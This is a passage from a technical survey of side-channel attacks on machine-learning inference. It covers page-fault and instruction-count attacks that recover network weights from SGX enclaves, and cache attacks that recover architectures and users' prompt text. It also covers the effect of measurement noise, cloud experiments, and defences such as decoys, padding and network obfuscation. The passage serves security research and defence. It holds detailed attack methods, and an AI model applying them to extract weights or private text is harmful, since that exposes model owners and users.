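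One outcome of the ReLU comparison reads an extra location on a page that the other outcome doesn't use. A host that keeps this page unavailable can tell the two outcomes apart from the page faults alone, so the attack doesn't need every address.

### How an exponential function reveals a weight

Ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't reveal a network's weights, but Spielman and colleagues recovered them from the activation function that follows it.

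A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total, z. Many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, require computing an exponential, eᶻ. The usual code for this contains comparisons, although Grover and colleagues treated sigmoid and tanh as safe.

If z is above 88.72, for example, eᶻ is too large for a 32-bit number. The routine in SGX's standard library checks for this and returns after 17 instructions. If z is below −103.97, the result is so small that it rounds to zero, and the routine returns after 18. Values in between take more instructions. The routine distinguishes 11 cases, so an attacker can infer roughly where z lies from the instruction count.

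One count gives only a range for z, but an attacker who chooses the network's inputs can search for the boundary between two ranges, where z has a known value.

Consider a neuron with one input x, an unknown positive weight w and an unknown bias b, so that z = wx + b. The attacker raises x until the count changes to 17 and then homes in on x₁, the input at which this starts to happen. Lowering x leads in the same way to x₂, the input at which the count becomes 18. The attacker now has two equations:

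wx₁ + b = 88.72

wx₂ + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias:

w = 192.69 / (x₁ − x₂)

b = 88.72 − wx₁

Suppose the boundaries are at x₁ = 352.88 and x₂ = −417.88. The difference is 770.76, so the weight is 192.69 / 770.76 = 0.25, and the bias is 88.72 − 0.25 × 352.88 = 0.5.

The attacker finds each boundary by binary search, querying the midpoint of the interval that must contain it and using the count to decide which half to keep. Each query settles one yes-or-no question, so it provides at most 1 bit. After 20 queries, an interval that was 1,000 wide is about 0.001 wide.

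A neuron with more inputs has more unknowns, and the attacker needs one equation for each. The equations have to come from at least two different boundaries. If they all came from the boundary at 88.72, each would have the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = 88.72 − b

Doubling every weight and the right-hand side would satisfy all of them equally well, so the attacker would learn the weights' relative sizes but not their actual values.

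### Recovering a whole first layer

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. The network ran inside an SGX enclave using TensorFlow Microlite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices. The first layer had 100 neurons, each of which applied an exponential function to its total. The layer had 1,200 unknown parameters, made up of 1,100 weights and 100 biases.

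The attacker controlled the operating system and knew the enclave's code and the network's architecture. The exponential routine was on a different page from the code that called it, so each neuron caused one visit to the routine's page, and the trace contained a separate instruction count for each neuron.

Before searching for boundaries, the attacker sets one input to a large value and keeps the others small. If the neuron's total overflows, that input's weight must be positive, and if it underflows, the weight must be negative. If neither happens, the attacker multiplies the large value by ten and tries again.

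The table shows how the accuracy improves with the number of search steps for each equation:

| Search steps | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 15,604% |
| 20 | 0.80% | 450% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 0.04% | 15% |

With 20 steps, the average error is below 1%, but at least one number is still badly wrong. These errors come mainly from solving 12 equations together, which can magnify a small error in the position of a boundary. Spielman and colleagues suspect that very small weights, or a mixture of very large and very small ones, make this worse. Using three more equations than necessary reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps.

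At 20 steps, the search takes 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 queries, plus a smaller number to find the signs and starting values. One published log shows 1,439 runs of the network in 953 seconds. At that rate, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours.

As a rough indication of how reliable the traces were, the same log lists four incomplete records and six failed checks, but no case in which the number of steps varied unpredictably. The attacker can recognise a faulty trace because its counts don't match any possible path through the code, and can then repeat the query. Repeating it works because the weights, unlike users' prompts, stay the same.

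Earlier model-stealing attacks that relied on queries alone needed about 100 queries for each unknown number, along with the network's output probabilities. Spielman and colleagues worked without the outputs, but their attack requires control of the host and a network that accepts extreme inputs. Some starting values in the log were as high as 10,000. A service that rescales its inputs to a narrow range would prevent the fast version of the attack.

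### Why deeper layers are harder

A plain exponential made the demonstration easy to follow, but Spielman and colleagues also attacked a network that uses the sigmoid, a more realistic activation function. The network multiplies two numbers and has a layer of four sigmoid neurons followed by a layer of eight. TensorFlow's sigmoid code also makes comparisons, at −9 and about 16.62, so the attacker could search for those boundaries instead. The average error in the first layer was 7% after 20 steps and 0.2% after 25.

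In the second layer, the attacker can't choose a neuron's inputs directly, because they are the first layer's outputs. But once the attacker knows the first layer's weights W and biases b, they can calculate which network input x would produce a desired set of outputs y:

x = W⁻¹ (f⁻¹(y) − b)

where f⁻¹ reverses the activation function.

However, a sigmoid always gives a number between 0 and 1, so the second layer's totals can't get near 88.72 or −103.97 unless that layer has unusually large weights or many inputs. The exponential routine has six more boundaries between about −1.04 and 1.04, but they form pairs on either side of zero. Because the routine runs the same number of instructions for 0.5 as for −0.5, the attacker learns the size of the total but not its sign.

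For the first neuron in the second layer, Spielman and colleagues found 35 combinations of inputs that reached a boundary, but they couldn't solve for its only five unknowns, four weights and a bias. More measurements of that neuron wouldn't have been enough. Reversing the sign of all five numbers reverses the sign of every total without changing its size, so the two versions of the neuron would produce identical instruction counts for every input.

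### Text from skipped neurons

In SparSEEty, Jo and colleagues used page faults, without single-stepping, to recover text from a confidential virtual machine. The victim was PowerInfer, a program that runs language models faster by skipping unnecessary work.

Each layer of a transformer includes a step that expands a token's list of numbers into a longer list, applies an activation function, and shrinks the list back to its original length. Each entry in the longer list belongs to one neuron. When the activation function is ReLU, most entries are zero. In the sparsest model that Jo and colleagues studied, the average neuron was active for 1.48% of tokens. A zero contributes nothing to the shrinking step, so PowerInfer doesn't read that neuron's weights, and which weights it reads depends on the token.

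Page faults are coarse, but they can still identify individual active neurons in most of the tested models. Each neuron in these models has 4,096 two-byte weights for this step, which fill 8,192 bytes, or two pages, so a fault on either page shows that the neuron was active. With four-bit weights, each neuron would take up only 2,048 bytes and two neurons would share a page, so the attacker would learn only that at least one of them was active.

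The host must first find out which pages hold each neuron's weights. It operates the virtual machine's disk, so it can see when the victim loads each part of the model file and which page the victim writes to next. During inference, the host also watches pages of code that the program runs between tokens. Faults on these pages separate the tokens, so the attacker gets a prompt's tokens in the right order. Gao and colleagues' attack on embedding lookups did not recover this order.

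### Choosing a hundred neurons

Every fault slows the model down, and a noticeable delay could alert the victim. Watching every neuron in the first layer made inference 33% to 114% slower. Jo and colleagues therefore looked for a small group of neurons that would still distinguish the tokens.

In the best case, 15 neurons could identify any token in a vocabulary of 32,000, because they have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible activation patterns. Real neurons provide less information because they are usually inactive and often respond to similar tokens. In one model with a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, a typical neuron is active 1.48% of the time and provides at most 0.11 bits per token. A hundred such neurons would provide at most about 11 bits, but identifying a token takes 15.6.

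Jo and colleagues began with the most informative neuron in the first layer and repeatedly added the one that contributed the most new information. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With 100 neurons chosen this way, the score was above 0.95 for all five models on all five sets of prompts. For OPT-6.7b, the sparsest model, 100 randomly chosen neurons gave a score below 0.1. Monitoring up to 100 neurons slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%.

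To turn patterns into words, the attacker runs a copy of the model, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, and tests them in that order. The attacker accepts the first token that would produce exactly the observed pattern. Requiring an exact match is practical because the trace has almost no errors. If the attacker misread a neuron, the test could reject the right token and accept a less likely one.

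Even so, different tokens can produce the same pattern when the attacker watches too few neurons. With 40 neurons on OPT-6.7b, the attacker reconstructed "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". With 30 neurons on another model, "November" became "September". In both cases the attacker could not tell the two tokens apart and chose the one to which the model assigned a higher probability.

### What SparSEEty needs

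The attack works only if the program skips inactive neurons and the attacker has the base model's weights. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could learn the patterns by sending chosen text to the victim, but they didn't test this.

Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, use activation functions that rarely produce zeros. Jo and colleagues modified PowerInfer to discard the smallest half of the values in each layer, so their results for these models don't apply to a server that runs them in the usual way.

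Private fine-tuning offered little protection. When the victim added an adapter that the attacker didn't have, the attack still reached a BLEU score of at least 0.98 on four of the models with 200 monitored neurons, and 0.91 on OPT-6.7b with 400.

Moving the busiest half of the neurons to a graphics processor meant the host could observe only the rest, which had a less predictable effect. With 50 neurons, reconstruction was still perfect for three models. With 400 neurons, the reconstruction score fell to 0.90 for Nemotron-3-8B and 0.03 for OPT-6.7b. In OPT-6.7b, most of the neurons that distinguish one token from another are among the busiest, which the host could no longer observe.

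### Architectures from instruction timings

Park and colleagues recovered architectures from SGX enclaves by single-stepping through the instructions and timing them instead of counting them. Their attack, DNN Latency Sequencing, works because different layers run different functions, each with its own pattern of fast and slow instructions.

One timing reveals very little, because most instructions take only a few clock cycles. Park and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to classify each timing in a sequence by the function that produced it. The order of the functions reveals the layer types and some of their settings, such as the activation function.

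They then used a statistical model to find the most likely path through each function, as a series of short blocks of code. Counting how many times a block repeats reveals sizes. For example, if a fully connected layer adds its biases in a loop and the block inside the loop runs three times, the layer has three outputs.

Park and colleagues trained the attack on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others, with three software libraries. Accuracy is the share of a network's layers and settings that the attack identified correctly:

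| Library | Average accuracy | Lowest for any network | Max-pooling window size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 71% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 58% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 72% |

The test networks followed the same rules as the training networks, which probably helped. Park and colleagues also tried two published designs on Darknet that didn't follow those rules. For LeNet, they identified every layer type but got settings wrong in one convolution and one pooling layer. For VGG-7, they got only one activation function wrong.

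These reconstructions also helped with another attack. Park and colleagues slightly altered images so that the reconstructed LeNet would misclassify them, and 57.8% of the images also fooled the real network. When they prepared the images on well-known or random networks instead, the success rate was at most 34%.

### Noise in the timings

The time an instruction takes depends on the state of the caches, memory transfers and the instructions around it. Park and colleagues reserved a processor core for the victim and fixed its clock speed to reduce this variation. They also averaged 50 traces of each victim, aligning them by the pages the victim used. If most traces showed three instructions during a visit to a page and one showed only two, they excluded that trace from the average for that visit.

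Each averaged Darknet trace contained about 4 million timings. The neural network labelled every timing correctly in 87 of the 100 traces and made fewer than ten mistakes in each of 12 others. It made about 570 mistakes in the remaining trace, which Park and colleagues attribute to measurement noise.

A few mistakes in a trace don't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because most settings affect several functions. The number of outputs in a fully connected layer, for example, determines the number of repetitions in six of Darknet's functions, so the attacker can check one count against another. The size of a max-pooling window affects only one function, which explains the low accuracy for that setting.

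Park and colleagues report that some interrupts covered more than one instruction, while Spielman and colleagues say that a suitably short timer always prevents this. Even if it does, only the counts become exact, because the marker in the page table shows that an instruction ran, but the attacker has no similar way to confirm how long it should have taken.

Even perfect timings would have left some layers ambiguous. Darknet runs identical instructions for a dropout layer and a cost layer, which measures a network's errors during training. Neither layer does any work during inference. Park and colleagues distinguished them by the layers before and after.

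### Computation that leaves the same trace every time

An exact trace of pages and instruction counts can reveal a secret only if the secret affects at least one of them. Whether it does can depend on details that the network's developer never sees. When Spielman and colleagues compiled TensorFlow Microlite without optimisation, the code for ReLU contained a conditional jump, so positive and negative values took different numbers of instructions. With the default settings, the compiler produced code without a jump and the counts were the same, which they describe as "more by accident than by design".

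PyTorch's softmax function also left no such differences, because it used vector instructions, which process several numbers at once without branching. Its sigmoid function called an ordinary exponential routine and did leak. The softmax result assumes the host is honest. A program in an SGX enclave usually relies on the host to report which instructions the processor supports. A malicious host could falsely report that vector instructions are unavailable, and PyTorch would switch to older code with branches.

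Code with constant counts may also be vulnerable to an attacker who can measure something other than those counts. *Frontal Attack* (2020) used interrupts to follow an enclave's execution path within a single page, which page faults alone can't do. Spielman and colleagues warn that the comparison instruction in the jump-free ReLU code may take longer for some numbers than for others.

Ordinary multiplication of matrices of a given size leaves the same trace whatever numbers they contain. Spielman and colleagues could calculate weights only because an exponential function followed the multiplication, and Jo and colleagues could recover text only because PowerInfer skipped part of the multiplication. If PowerInfer had read every neuron's weights for every token, all 100 monitored neurons would have caused a fault each time. The host could still have counted the tokens, but every token would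 have produced the same pattern of faults.

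## How noise changes what can be recovered

A host system can record page accesses almost without error, but an ordinary program has to infer the victim's accesses from timings, and some of its inferences are wrong. Whether the attacker can correct them depends on the kind of error and on whether the victim repeats the computation.

### Four kinds of error

An attacker can miss an event, record one that never happened, mistake several events for one, or record an event at the wrong time.

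Hong and colleagues describe two ways Flush+Reload can miss a function call. The victim may call the function while the attacker is reloading it, so the attacker still measures a slow read. Another program may also push the function out of the cache after the victim calls it but before the attacker checks. With Prime+Probe, the attacker has to refill the cache set after each detection and can miss an access that arrives before the refill is complete.

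Many false events come from prefetchers, which the attacker's own program can trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried standard Flush+Reload on the 32,768 rows of an embedding table, they recorded about 5.6 million false hits per second, or 171 per row. A model generating 100 tokens per second causes only 100 real hits per second. Recent Intel processors have a prefetcher that recognises lists of memory addresses and fetches the data at each address, and the attacker's program kept a list of the addresses of the rows it had to check. Storing the addresses in a disguised form solved the problem.

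Other programs rarely cause false events in Flush+Reload, because they would have to use the same shared memory. But a second program that runs TensorFlow does use it, and the attacker can't tell which program made a call. In Prime+Probe, a program can cause a false event if its data falls into the monitored set. Only programs running on the same core can do this on the L1 cache, but any program on the chip can do it on the last-level cache (LLC), including those of other cloud customers.

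Events merge in a trace when the attacker measures too slowly, which contributed to the featureless L1 traces that Liu and colleagues recorded. Weiss and colleagues tried to observe the detokeniser's table through the LLC but gave up because the table spans too many cache sets to check during the brief lookup.

Timing jitter changes the intervals between events but not their order. It most affects attacks such as Cache Telepathy, which calculates matrix sizes from how long the library spends on each block. A slowdown that affects the whole multiplication equally has little effect, because the formulas use the ratio of two block times. If the slowdown begins halfway through the multiplication, the ratio changes and the attacker calculates the wrong size.

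| Error | Flush+Reload | Prime+Probe on L1 | Prime+Probe on the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | The call coincides with the reload, or another program evicts the line | The access arrives while the attacker is refilling the set | As on L1, but refilling takes longer |
| False events | Prefetching; other programs that use the same library | Prefetching; other programs on the same core | Prefetching; all other programs on the chip |
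| Merged events | Mainly when the attacker monitors many lines | Common for short, repeated accesses | More common, because each probe is slower |
| Timing jitter | Interrupts, changes in clock speed, competition for memory | The same | The same, with coarser time resolution |

### Errors that differ from run to run

Hong and colleagues compared ten runs of DeepRecon to see whether the errors followed a pattern that an attacker could filter out. They found none, as the types and positions of the errors changed each time. This rules out a simple filter, but an attacker who can record the same computation repeatedly can remove the errors by taking the majority reading for each operation, since different traces have errors in different places.

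The ResNet50 trace that Hong and colleagues print fits this description only partly. In one block the last convolution is missing, and in another the attacker detected a ReLU but not the convolution before it. These look like random misses. But in all four blocks whose shortcut has its own convolution, the convolution without a ReLU appears at the start of the block instead of near the end, where it was expected. TensorFlow probably ran the shortcut's convolution first. If so, the measurement was right, the expected order was wrong, and more traces would show the same order.

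### What a majority vote achieves

DeepRecon's error totals for ResNet50 correspond to between 1% and 2% of its 173 operations. Suppose that the attacker gets each operation wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The probability that a single trace has no errors is

0.98¹⁷³ ≈ 0.03.

Only about 3% of traces would be perfect, and the average trace would contain three or four errors.

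Now suppose the attacker records five inferences and accepts whatever at least three of the traces agree on. The vote gets an operation wrong only if three or more traces are wrong about it, which has a probability of

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078.

The probability that all 173 operations are right is then (1 − 0.000078)¹⁷³, or about 99%.

The table gives the probability of a perfect sequence for other error rates and numbers of traces:

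| Error rate per operation | One trace | Three traces | Five traces | Fifteen traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 81% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 28% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 23% | 99% |

An attacker who gets one in ten operations wrong still needs only 15 inferences, which a busy server may perform in a few seconds. Moderate random noise therefore only delays an attacker who is trying to recover a fixed secret.

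The calculation relies on three assumptions, one of which is that errors in different traces are independent. If the attacker misses the same operation in most runs, the result of voting will miss it too. DeepRecon's merge counts for ResNet101 were about three times too high in every test, and more traces would not have corrected them.

The traces must also line up. If one trace misses the fourth operation, its record of the fifth operation sits next to the other traces' record of the fourth, and every later comparison is off by one. The attacker therefore has to find the missing or extra events in each trace before comparing them. This is easy when most of each trace is correct. It is harder in a network such as ResNet50, where long stretches look alike and a missing event could belong in several places.

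Finally, the victim must do the same thing each time. A framework that runs two branches of a network in parallel may finish them in a different order on each run. A server that batches requests may process three inputs in one run and eight in the next, which changes the number or size of its matrix multiplications.

Averaging also reduces timing jitter. If the measurements are independent and centred on the true value, the typical error of their average falls with the square root of the number of runs. In the earlier example of a layer with 64 filters, the attacker got the right width as long as the timing error stayed below about 9.6%. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, a single measurement meets that limit 37% of the time. An average of 16 measurements has a standard deviation of 5% and meets it about 95% of the time. But if competition for memory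 always slows the small blocks more than the large ones, the average will converge to the wrong value.

### Secrets that the victim processes once

An attacker can combine traces of an architecture in this way, but not traces of a single-shot secret such as a private answer.

Even a low error rate matters because an attacker can't go back and observe the tokens they missed. At the 97.66% detection rate that Weiss and colleagues measured, the probability of detecting all of an answer's first 32 tokens is 0.9766³², or about 47%, if misses are independent.

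The attacker can still average traces during preparation. Weiss and colleagues used 30 traces of each token to learn its typical cache pattern, then had to recognise the token from a single trace. Averaging makes the learned pattern more accurate but does not reduce the noise in the one trace of the private text.

Some secrets fall between the two cases. An application may put the same hidden instructions before every user's question. Unless the software saves the result of processing them, an attacker can record traces of these instructions many times, even though each question appears only once. The attacker also gets several attempts at a password or API key that comes up repeatedly in a conversation.

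The digital signature scheme that Zhao and colleagues attacked uses a new secret number, called a nonce, for every signature, so an attacker can't average several traces of the same nonce. But the private key stays the same, and an attacker can use known methods to calculate it from parts of several nonces. The attacker can therefore discard poor traces and wait for better ones. A private conversation has no fixed key, so the parts an attacker misses stay unknown unless the context reveals them.

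### Correcting errors from a single trace

An attacker with only one trace can use what they know about the secret to correct errors in the trace. This works for the same reason a reader can understand a sentence with a missing letter. Most combinations of letters are not words, so an error usually produces something recognisably wrong.

Network architectures have similar rules. In ResNet50, for example, each merge comes after three or four convolutions, so when Hong and colleagues saw a block with only two, they could tell that one was missing. But if the attacker misses a convolution in a block of four, the result looks like a normal block of three. To detect that error, the attacker needs another rule, for example that a shortcut has its own convolution wherever the size of the data changes.

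Liu and colleagues used rules about sizes to repair eight of eleven mistakes in DeepCache's L1 results. Deng and colleagues go further and choose the types, settings and connections of all the layers together, so that strong evidence about one layer can correct weak evidence about its neighbours. They recovered the complete sequence of operations in ResNet-18 and every shortcut from single traces in 83.3% of trials. A trial could count towards this figure even if some layers' settings were wrong.

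For text, a language model can correct some errors. To find out how many their model could correct, Weiss and colleagues added more after each trace had been converted to a group label. With a chosen probability, they deleted the label, inserted a false one or replaced it with another. At a probability of 15%, a 32-token opening has about five added errors, on top of the roughly one in four labels that were already wrong. The success rate fell from 57.5% to about 30%, and about 10% of the reconstructions were still very close to the original in meaning.

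Results by Gao and colleagues suggest that a language model needs some indication of where the errors are. When they withheld token timings from their model, the character similarity of the recovered answers fell by 12.7 percentage points. When they removed the model and joined up the detected tokens, similarity fell by only 10.3 points. Using the model without timings was therefore slightly worse than using no model, probably because it replaced correct tokens with more likely ones.

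The attacker doesn't have to know the exact error rate beforehand. Gao and colleagues trained their model on artificial traces with different amounts of noise. The results were consistently good when the chance of dropping a token, and of adding a false one, was from 10% to 40%, but accuracy declined above 50%.

Repeated traces and prior knowledge correct different errors. Fifteen traces of an unconventional network will reveal its unusual layers because they appear in every trace, but a rule learned from conventional networks would remove them.

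### Measurements in a public cloud

Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of noise on a cloud service with real customers. They used Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs for short periods on shared machines, and repeated their main experiments over five days at four different times of day.

Zhao and colleagues first measured how often other programs accessed a randomly chosen set in the last-level cache. The average was 0.29 accesses per millisecond on a quiet laboratory machine and 11.5 on Cloud Run, about 40 times as many. Results between 3 and 5 a.m. were nearly the same as during the day. They suspect that Google uses fewer machines when demand is low, which keeps each one busy.

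Noise interferes even before the attack begins, while the attacker looks for addresses that share a cache set. The attacker loads a group of addresses and checks whether they evicted a test line. If another customer evicts the line first, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion. One older method takes about 4.6 milliseconds to find its first useful address, during which other programs use the set 53 times on average. A faster check of the same number of addresses takes 0.135 milliseconds and has an 18.4% chance of avoiding interference.

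| Method of finding addresses for one cache set | Success on a quiet machine | Success on Cloud Run |
|---|---|---|
| Prime+Scope | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Best older method | 98.8% | 56.0% |
| New method by Zhao and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.1% |

All three methods look equally good on the quiet machine, and their differences appear only under load. A success rate measured on an idle laboratory machine is therefore little help in predicting which attacks will work in a cloud.

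Monitoring the victim presents a similar problem. Prime+Scope can check a set in 94 cycles, but preparing the set for the next check takes thousands. Zhao and colleagues accepted a slightly slower check of 118 cycles and reduced the preparation to about 1,100. They then had a test program access a set at regular intervals and counted how many accesses each method detected. The two Prime+Scope columns show different ways of preparing the set:

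| Time between accesses | New method | Prime+Scope, first variant | Prime+Scope, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cycles | 84.1% | 15.4% | 6.0% |
| 100,000 cycles | 91.1% | 82.1% | 36.9% |

Even with 100,000 cycles between accesses, the best method missed about one access in eleven. Many of the first Prime+Scope variant's misses occurred because another customer had just used the cache set, and the attacker was still preparing it again when the test program accessed it.

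Zhao and colleagues identified the victim's cache set by the timing of its accesses. In one pair of recordings, they saw 50 accesses to the victim's set and 48 to an unrelated one, so they could not tell the sets apart by counting. But the victim, a signing program, accessed its set about every 4,850 cycles, which produced a clear peak in the recording's frequency spectrum. When they knew the address of the relevant code within its memory page, they found the right set in 94.1% of attempts, and successful attempts took 6.1 seconds on average. Without that address, they succeeded in 73.9% of attempts, and the average time was three minutes.

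Zhao and colleagues tried the full attack on 52 pairs of programs, each pair sharing a machine, and obtained a signal in 47. The median trace revealed 81% of the nonce, or about 460 of 571 bits, and on average 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took about 19 seconds once the two programs were on the same machine. The researchers supplied the victim program, which ran an outdated version of OpenSSL with a known weakness, but the noise came from real customers. According to the paper, Amazon had dismissed such attacks on its own cloud as impractical.

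### How far results from quiet machines carry over

None of the processor-cache attacks on neural networks discussed so far was reported with a comparable test in a public cloud. The closest evidence is the signature attack, and attacking a neural network is easier in some ways and harder in others.

A layer often takes milliseconds, while the signing program's accesses were about 2.4 microseconds apart. Merged events should therefore be less of a problem for an attacker who only wants the order of the layers. The architecture also stays the same between inferences, so the attacker can combine traces from many of them.

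Background accesses can far outnumber the function calls an attacker wants to detect. Suppose one inference of ResNet50 takes 100 milliseconds and the attacker monitors the cache set that holds the convolution function. At the rate measured on Cloud Run, other programs would access that set about 1,150 times during the inference, while the network would call the function 53 times. The calls recur at the same points in every inference and the background accesses don't, so averaging over many inferences could in principle separate them. This requires the timing of each call to vary by much less than the average gap between background accesses, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nobody seems to have measured this variation on a busy server.

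Attacks that watch loops inside a layer have a stronger and more regular signal, but they need more detail from it. DeepCache monitored 64 sets of the LLC on a desktop computer. If one round of measurements took 10 microseconds, other programs would disturb about seven of the 64 sets per round at the Cloud Run rate, compared with one set every five rounds at the quiet rate. Liu and colleagues trained DeepCache to ignore noise on traces they recorded themselves, so its accuracy under this load is unknown. They also prepared the LLC attack using large memory pages, which Cloud Run doesn't provide. The L1 version wouldn't work there, since cloud providers generally prevent two customers from using the same core at once.

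The published accuracies of Cache Telepathy and DeepCache are therefore best read as results for a lightly used machine. They are good evidence that the information reaches the cache, but they don't reliably indicate how much of it an attacker could collect from a shared server, particularly when the attack depends on timing individual blocks.

Results for local language models should carry over better, because the researchers used the kind of computer victims would use. Even so, modest changes had large effects. When Weiss and colleagues moved from older Intel processors to a 13th-generation one, their success rate for the openings of Phi-3-mini's answers fell from around 60% to 38.4%, a drop they link to more active prefetchers. On one of the older machines, the success rate halved in a live test with an AI agent. They don't report a live test on the newer processor, where both problems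 would occur together. Gao and colleagues got consistent results on three recent Intel processors, probably because Flush+Reload on a whole embedding row gives a much clearer signal than Prime+Probe on L1. Neither group reports how its attack performs while the user plays a video or compiles a program.

The research also leaves gaps on batching and multithreading. Gao and colleagues varied how many tokens of a single prompt the program processes together, which changed the results by only about 4%. Serving several users at once is different because tokens from different conversations would alternate in the trace. Gu and colleagues ran into this problem on graphics processors and could no longer match answers to prompts. Yan and colleagues restricted their victim to one thread, but servers normally use many.

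One experiment would answer most of these questions. Researchers could run a network on a server with a non-inclusive cache and vary the background load, the number of threads and the batch size. They would record each inference both with the attack and with a tool that logs every memory access exactly. Comparing the records would show how often each kind of error occurs and whether errors recur in the same places, which determines whether averaging can remove them. Ding and colleagues made part of this comparison when they tested their attack with exact records of the experts a model used, but they compared final accuracy, not individual errors.

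## Defences, tested against exact and noisy traces

A defence can add noise to the attacker's trace, remove something the attacker can observe, or change the program so its memory accesses no longer reveal the secret. Only defences that change the exact trace can stop an attacker who sees it without noise.

### Decoys and random padding

Because DeepRecon can't tell which program called a library function, a second program that uses the same library adds false calls to the trace. To test this defence against their own attack, Hong and colleagues ran ResNet50 while training a tiny network beside it:

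| Layers in the decoy | Convolutions observed (true: 53) | ReLUs observed (true: 49) | Merges observed (true: 16) | Total errors | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.9 s |
| One convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.8 s |
| One convolution, one ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.9 s |
| Two convolutions, two ReLUs, one merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.3 s |

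Inference took 33% to 47% longer with a decoy. These percentages may not apply to other systems, because 18 seconds is very slow for ResNet50, which Grover and colleagues ran in 4.5 seconds on a single core.

The error totals also exaggerate how much the attacker lost. With the smallest decoy, the ReLU count was still nearly right. Of the six networks whose counts appeared earlier, only ResNet50 has close to 47 ReLUs, so an attacker could still pick it out from that count alone. All three decoys left the counts of pooling and fully connected layers almost unchanged.

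An attacker who knew about the decoy could try to remove its calls from the trace. The decoy is a tiny network that repeats the same few operations, and training it also calls the function that DeepRecon monitors to detect training.

In their 2020 paper, Hong and colleagues raised a more general objection. A decoy scrambles the order of operations in a single trace, but the victim's own calls follow the same sequence in every inference. With many traces, an attacker can search for recurring sequences, which is how Hong and colleagues found the repeated blocks in ProxylessNAS-CPU. They did not test this method against a decoy. The decoy's calls would recur too, but an attacker should be able to tell a two-layer pattern from a fifty-layer one.

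They make the same objection to padding matrices with a random number of zeros, which hides a layer's size in a single trace. Padding can only make a matrix larger, so the attacker may not need to average. Suppose a layer has 64 filters and the program adds between 0 and 64 empty ones at each inference, chosen uniformly. The chance that at least one inference has no padding is 79% after 100 inferences and 99% after 300. An attacker who measures sizes exactly can then take the smallest as the layer's true size.

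Fixed padding doesn't have this weakness. If the program always pads the layer to 128 filters, the exact trace is the same whether the layer has 64, 100 or 128 filters, however many inferences the attacker records. For a layer with 100 filters, this requires 28% more arithmetic in that layer, and the next layer also has more input to process.

Hong and colleagues also propose shuffling independent operations so that they run in a different order each time. The program needs extra memory to hold intermediate results. The researchers expect the inconsistent traces to leave the attacker with exponentially many candidate networks.

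Over many inferences, however, shuffling could reveal connections that a fixed order hides. If two operations sometimes run in one order and sometimes in the other, neither needs the other's result. An order that never changes is also informative if the attacker knows that the program shuffles whatever it can. In ToyNet, each operation before the addition needs the result of the previous one, so the order would never change, and the attacker could rule out every candidate graph with operations on both branches. That would leave four of the ten graphs that remain possible without shuffling.

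### Running a disguised network

A developer can also rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers using different layers. An attacker with an exact trace then recovers the rewritten network instead of the original. If the rewritten network stays the same across inferences, recording more of them doesn't reveal the original.

Hong and colleagues tried a partial version in 2018. They changed three of ResNet50's 16 blocks, inserting layers that preserve the size of the data and splitting paths with shortcuts into separate paths without them. DeepRecon then made 29 errors in 173 operations, and inference time rose from 17.9 to 24.0 seconds. The smallest decoy slowed inference by about as much and caused over 40 times as many errors, but its false calls were easier to separate from the real ones.

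*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) automated the rewriting. It can split a convolution with 128 filters into four with 32 filters each and join the outputs, insert a layer that returns its input unchanged, or stop the compiler from fusing operations. It tries many combinations of these changes and recombines the best to find the one that causes a trained attack to make the most errors within a time limit.

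The evaluation measured the tool's success by edit distance, the number of layers an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered sequence. Dividing this by the number of layers in the original gives the layer error rate. For ResNet-18, the tool reached a rate of 2.44, or about 44 edits, and made inference only 2% slower.

These results come from GPU traces, not CPU cache traces. Li and colleagues recorded running times, memory traffic and cache use with NVIDIA's profiling software and assumed that the attacker had the same accurate data. The attacker in their test therefore has nearly perfect data but doesn't know that the developer has disguised the network.

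The original network can be easy to find even when the error rate is high. Suppose a network consists of a convolution, a pooling layer, another convolution and a fully connected layer, and the tool splits each convolution into four. The attacker recovers ten layers instead of four and would need six deletions to correct the sequence, an error rate of 1.5. But an attacker who notices groups of four equal convolutions whose outputs are joined can merge each group into one convolution, which reduces the error rate to zero.

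NeuroUnlock, a later attack, learns to reverse such changes automatically. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) tested it on networks disguised with NeurObfuscator and reported a remaining error rate of only 0.31.

DNN-Alias uses similar changes, but to make the layers resemble each other. It looks for combinations of changes that reduce the variation in running time and memory traffic between layers. NeuroUnlock's average error rate against it was 0.9, although the paper's introduction gives 1.1. The developer could limit how much inference slowed down, and the tests used limits of 20% and 60%.

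Ahmadi and colleagues also used profiler data from a GPU. In their ResNet-20 example, the standard deviation of the layers' running times fell by 32%, which leaves large differences between layers. An attacker who measures without error can use even small differences, so the layers would need identical traces to be indistinguishable.

### Edit distance or usefulness

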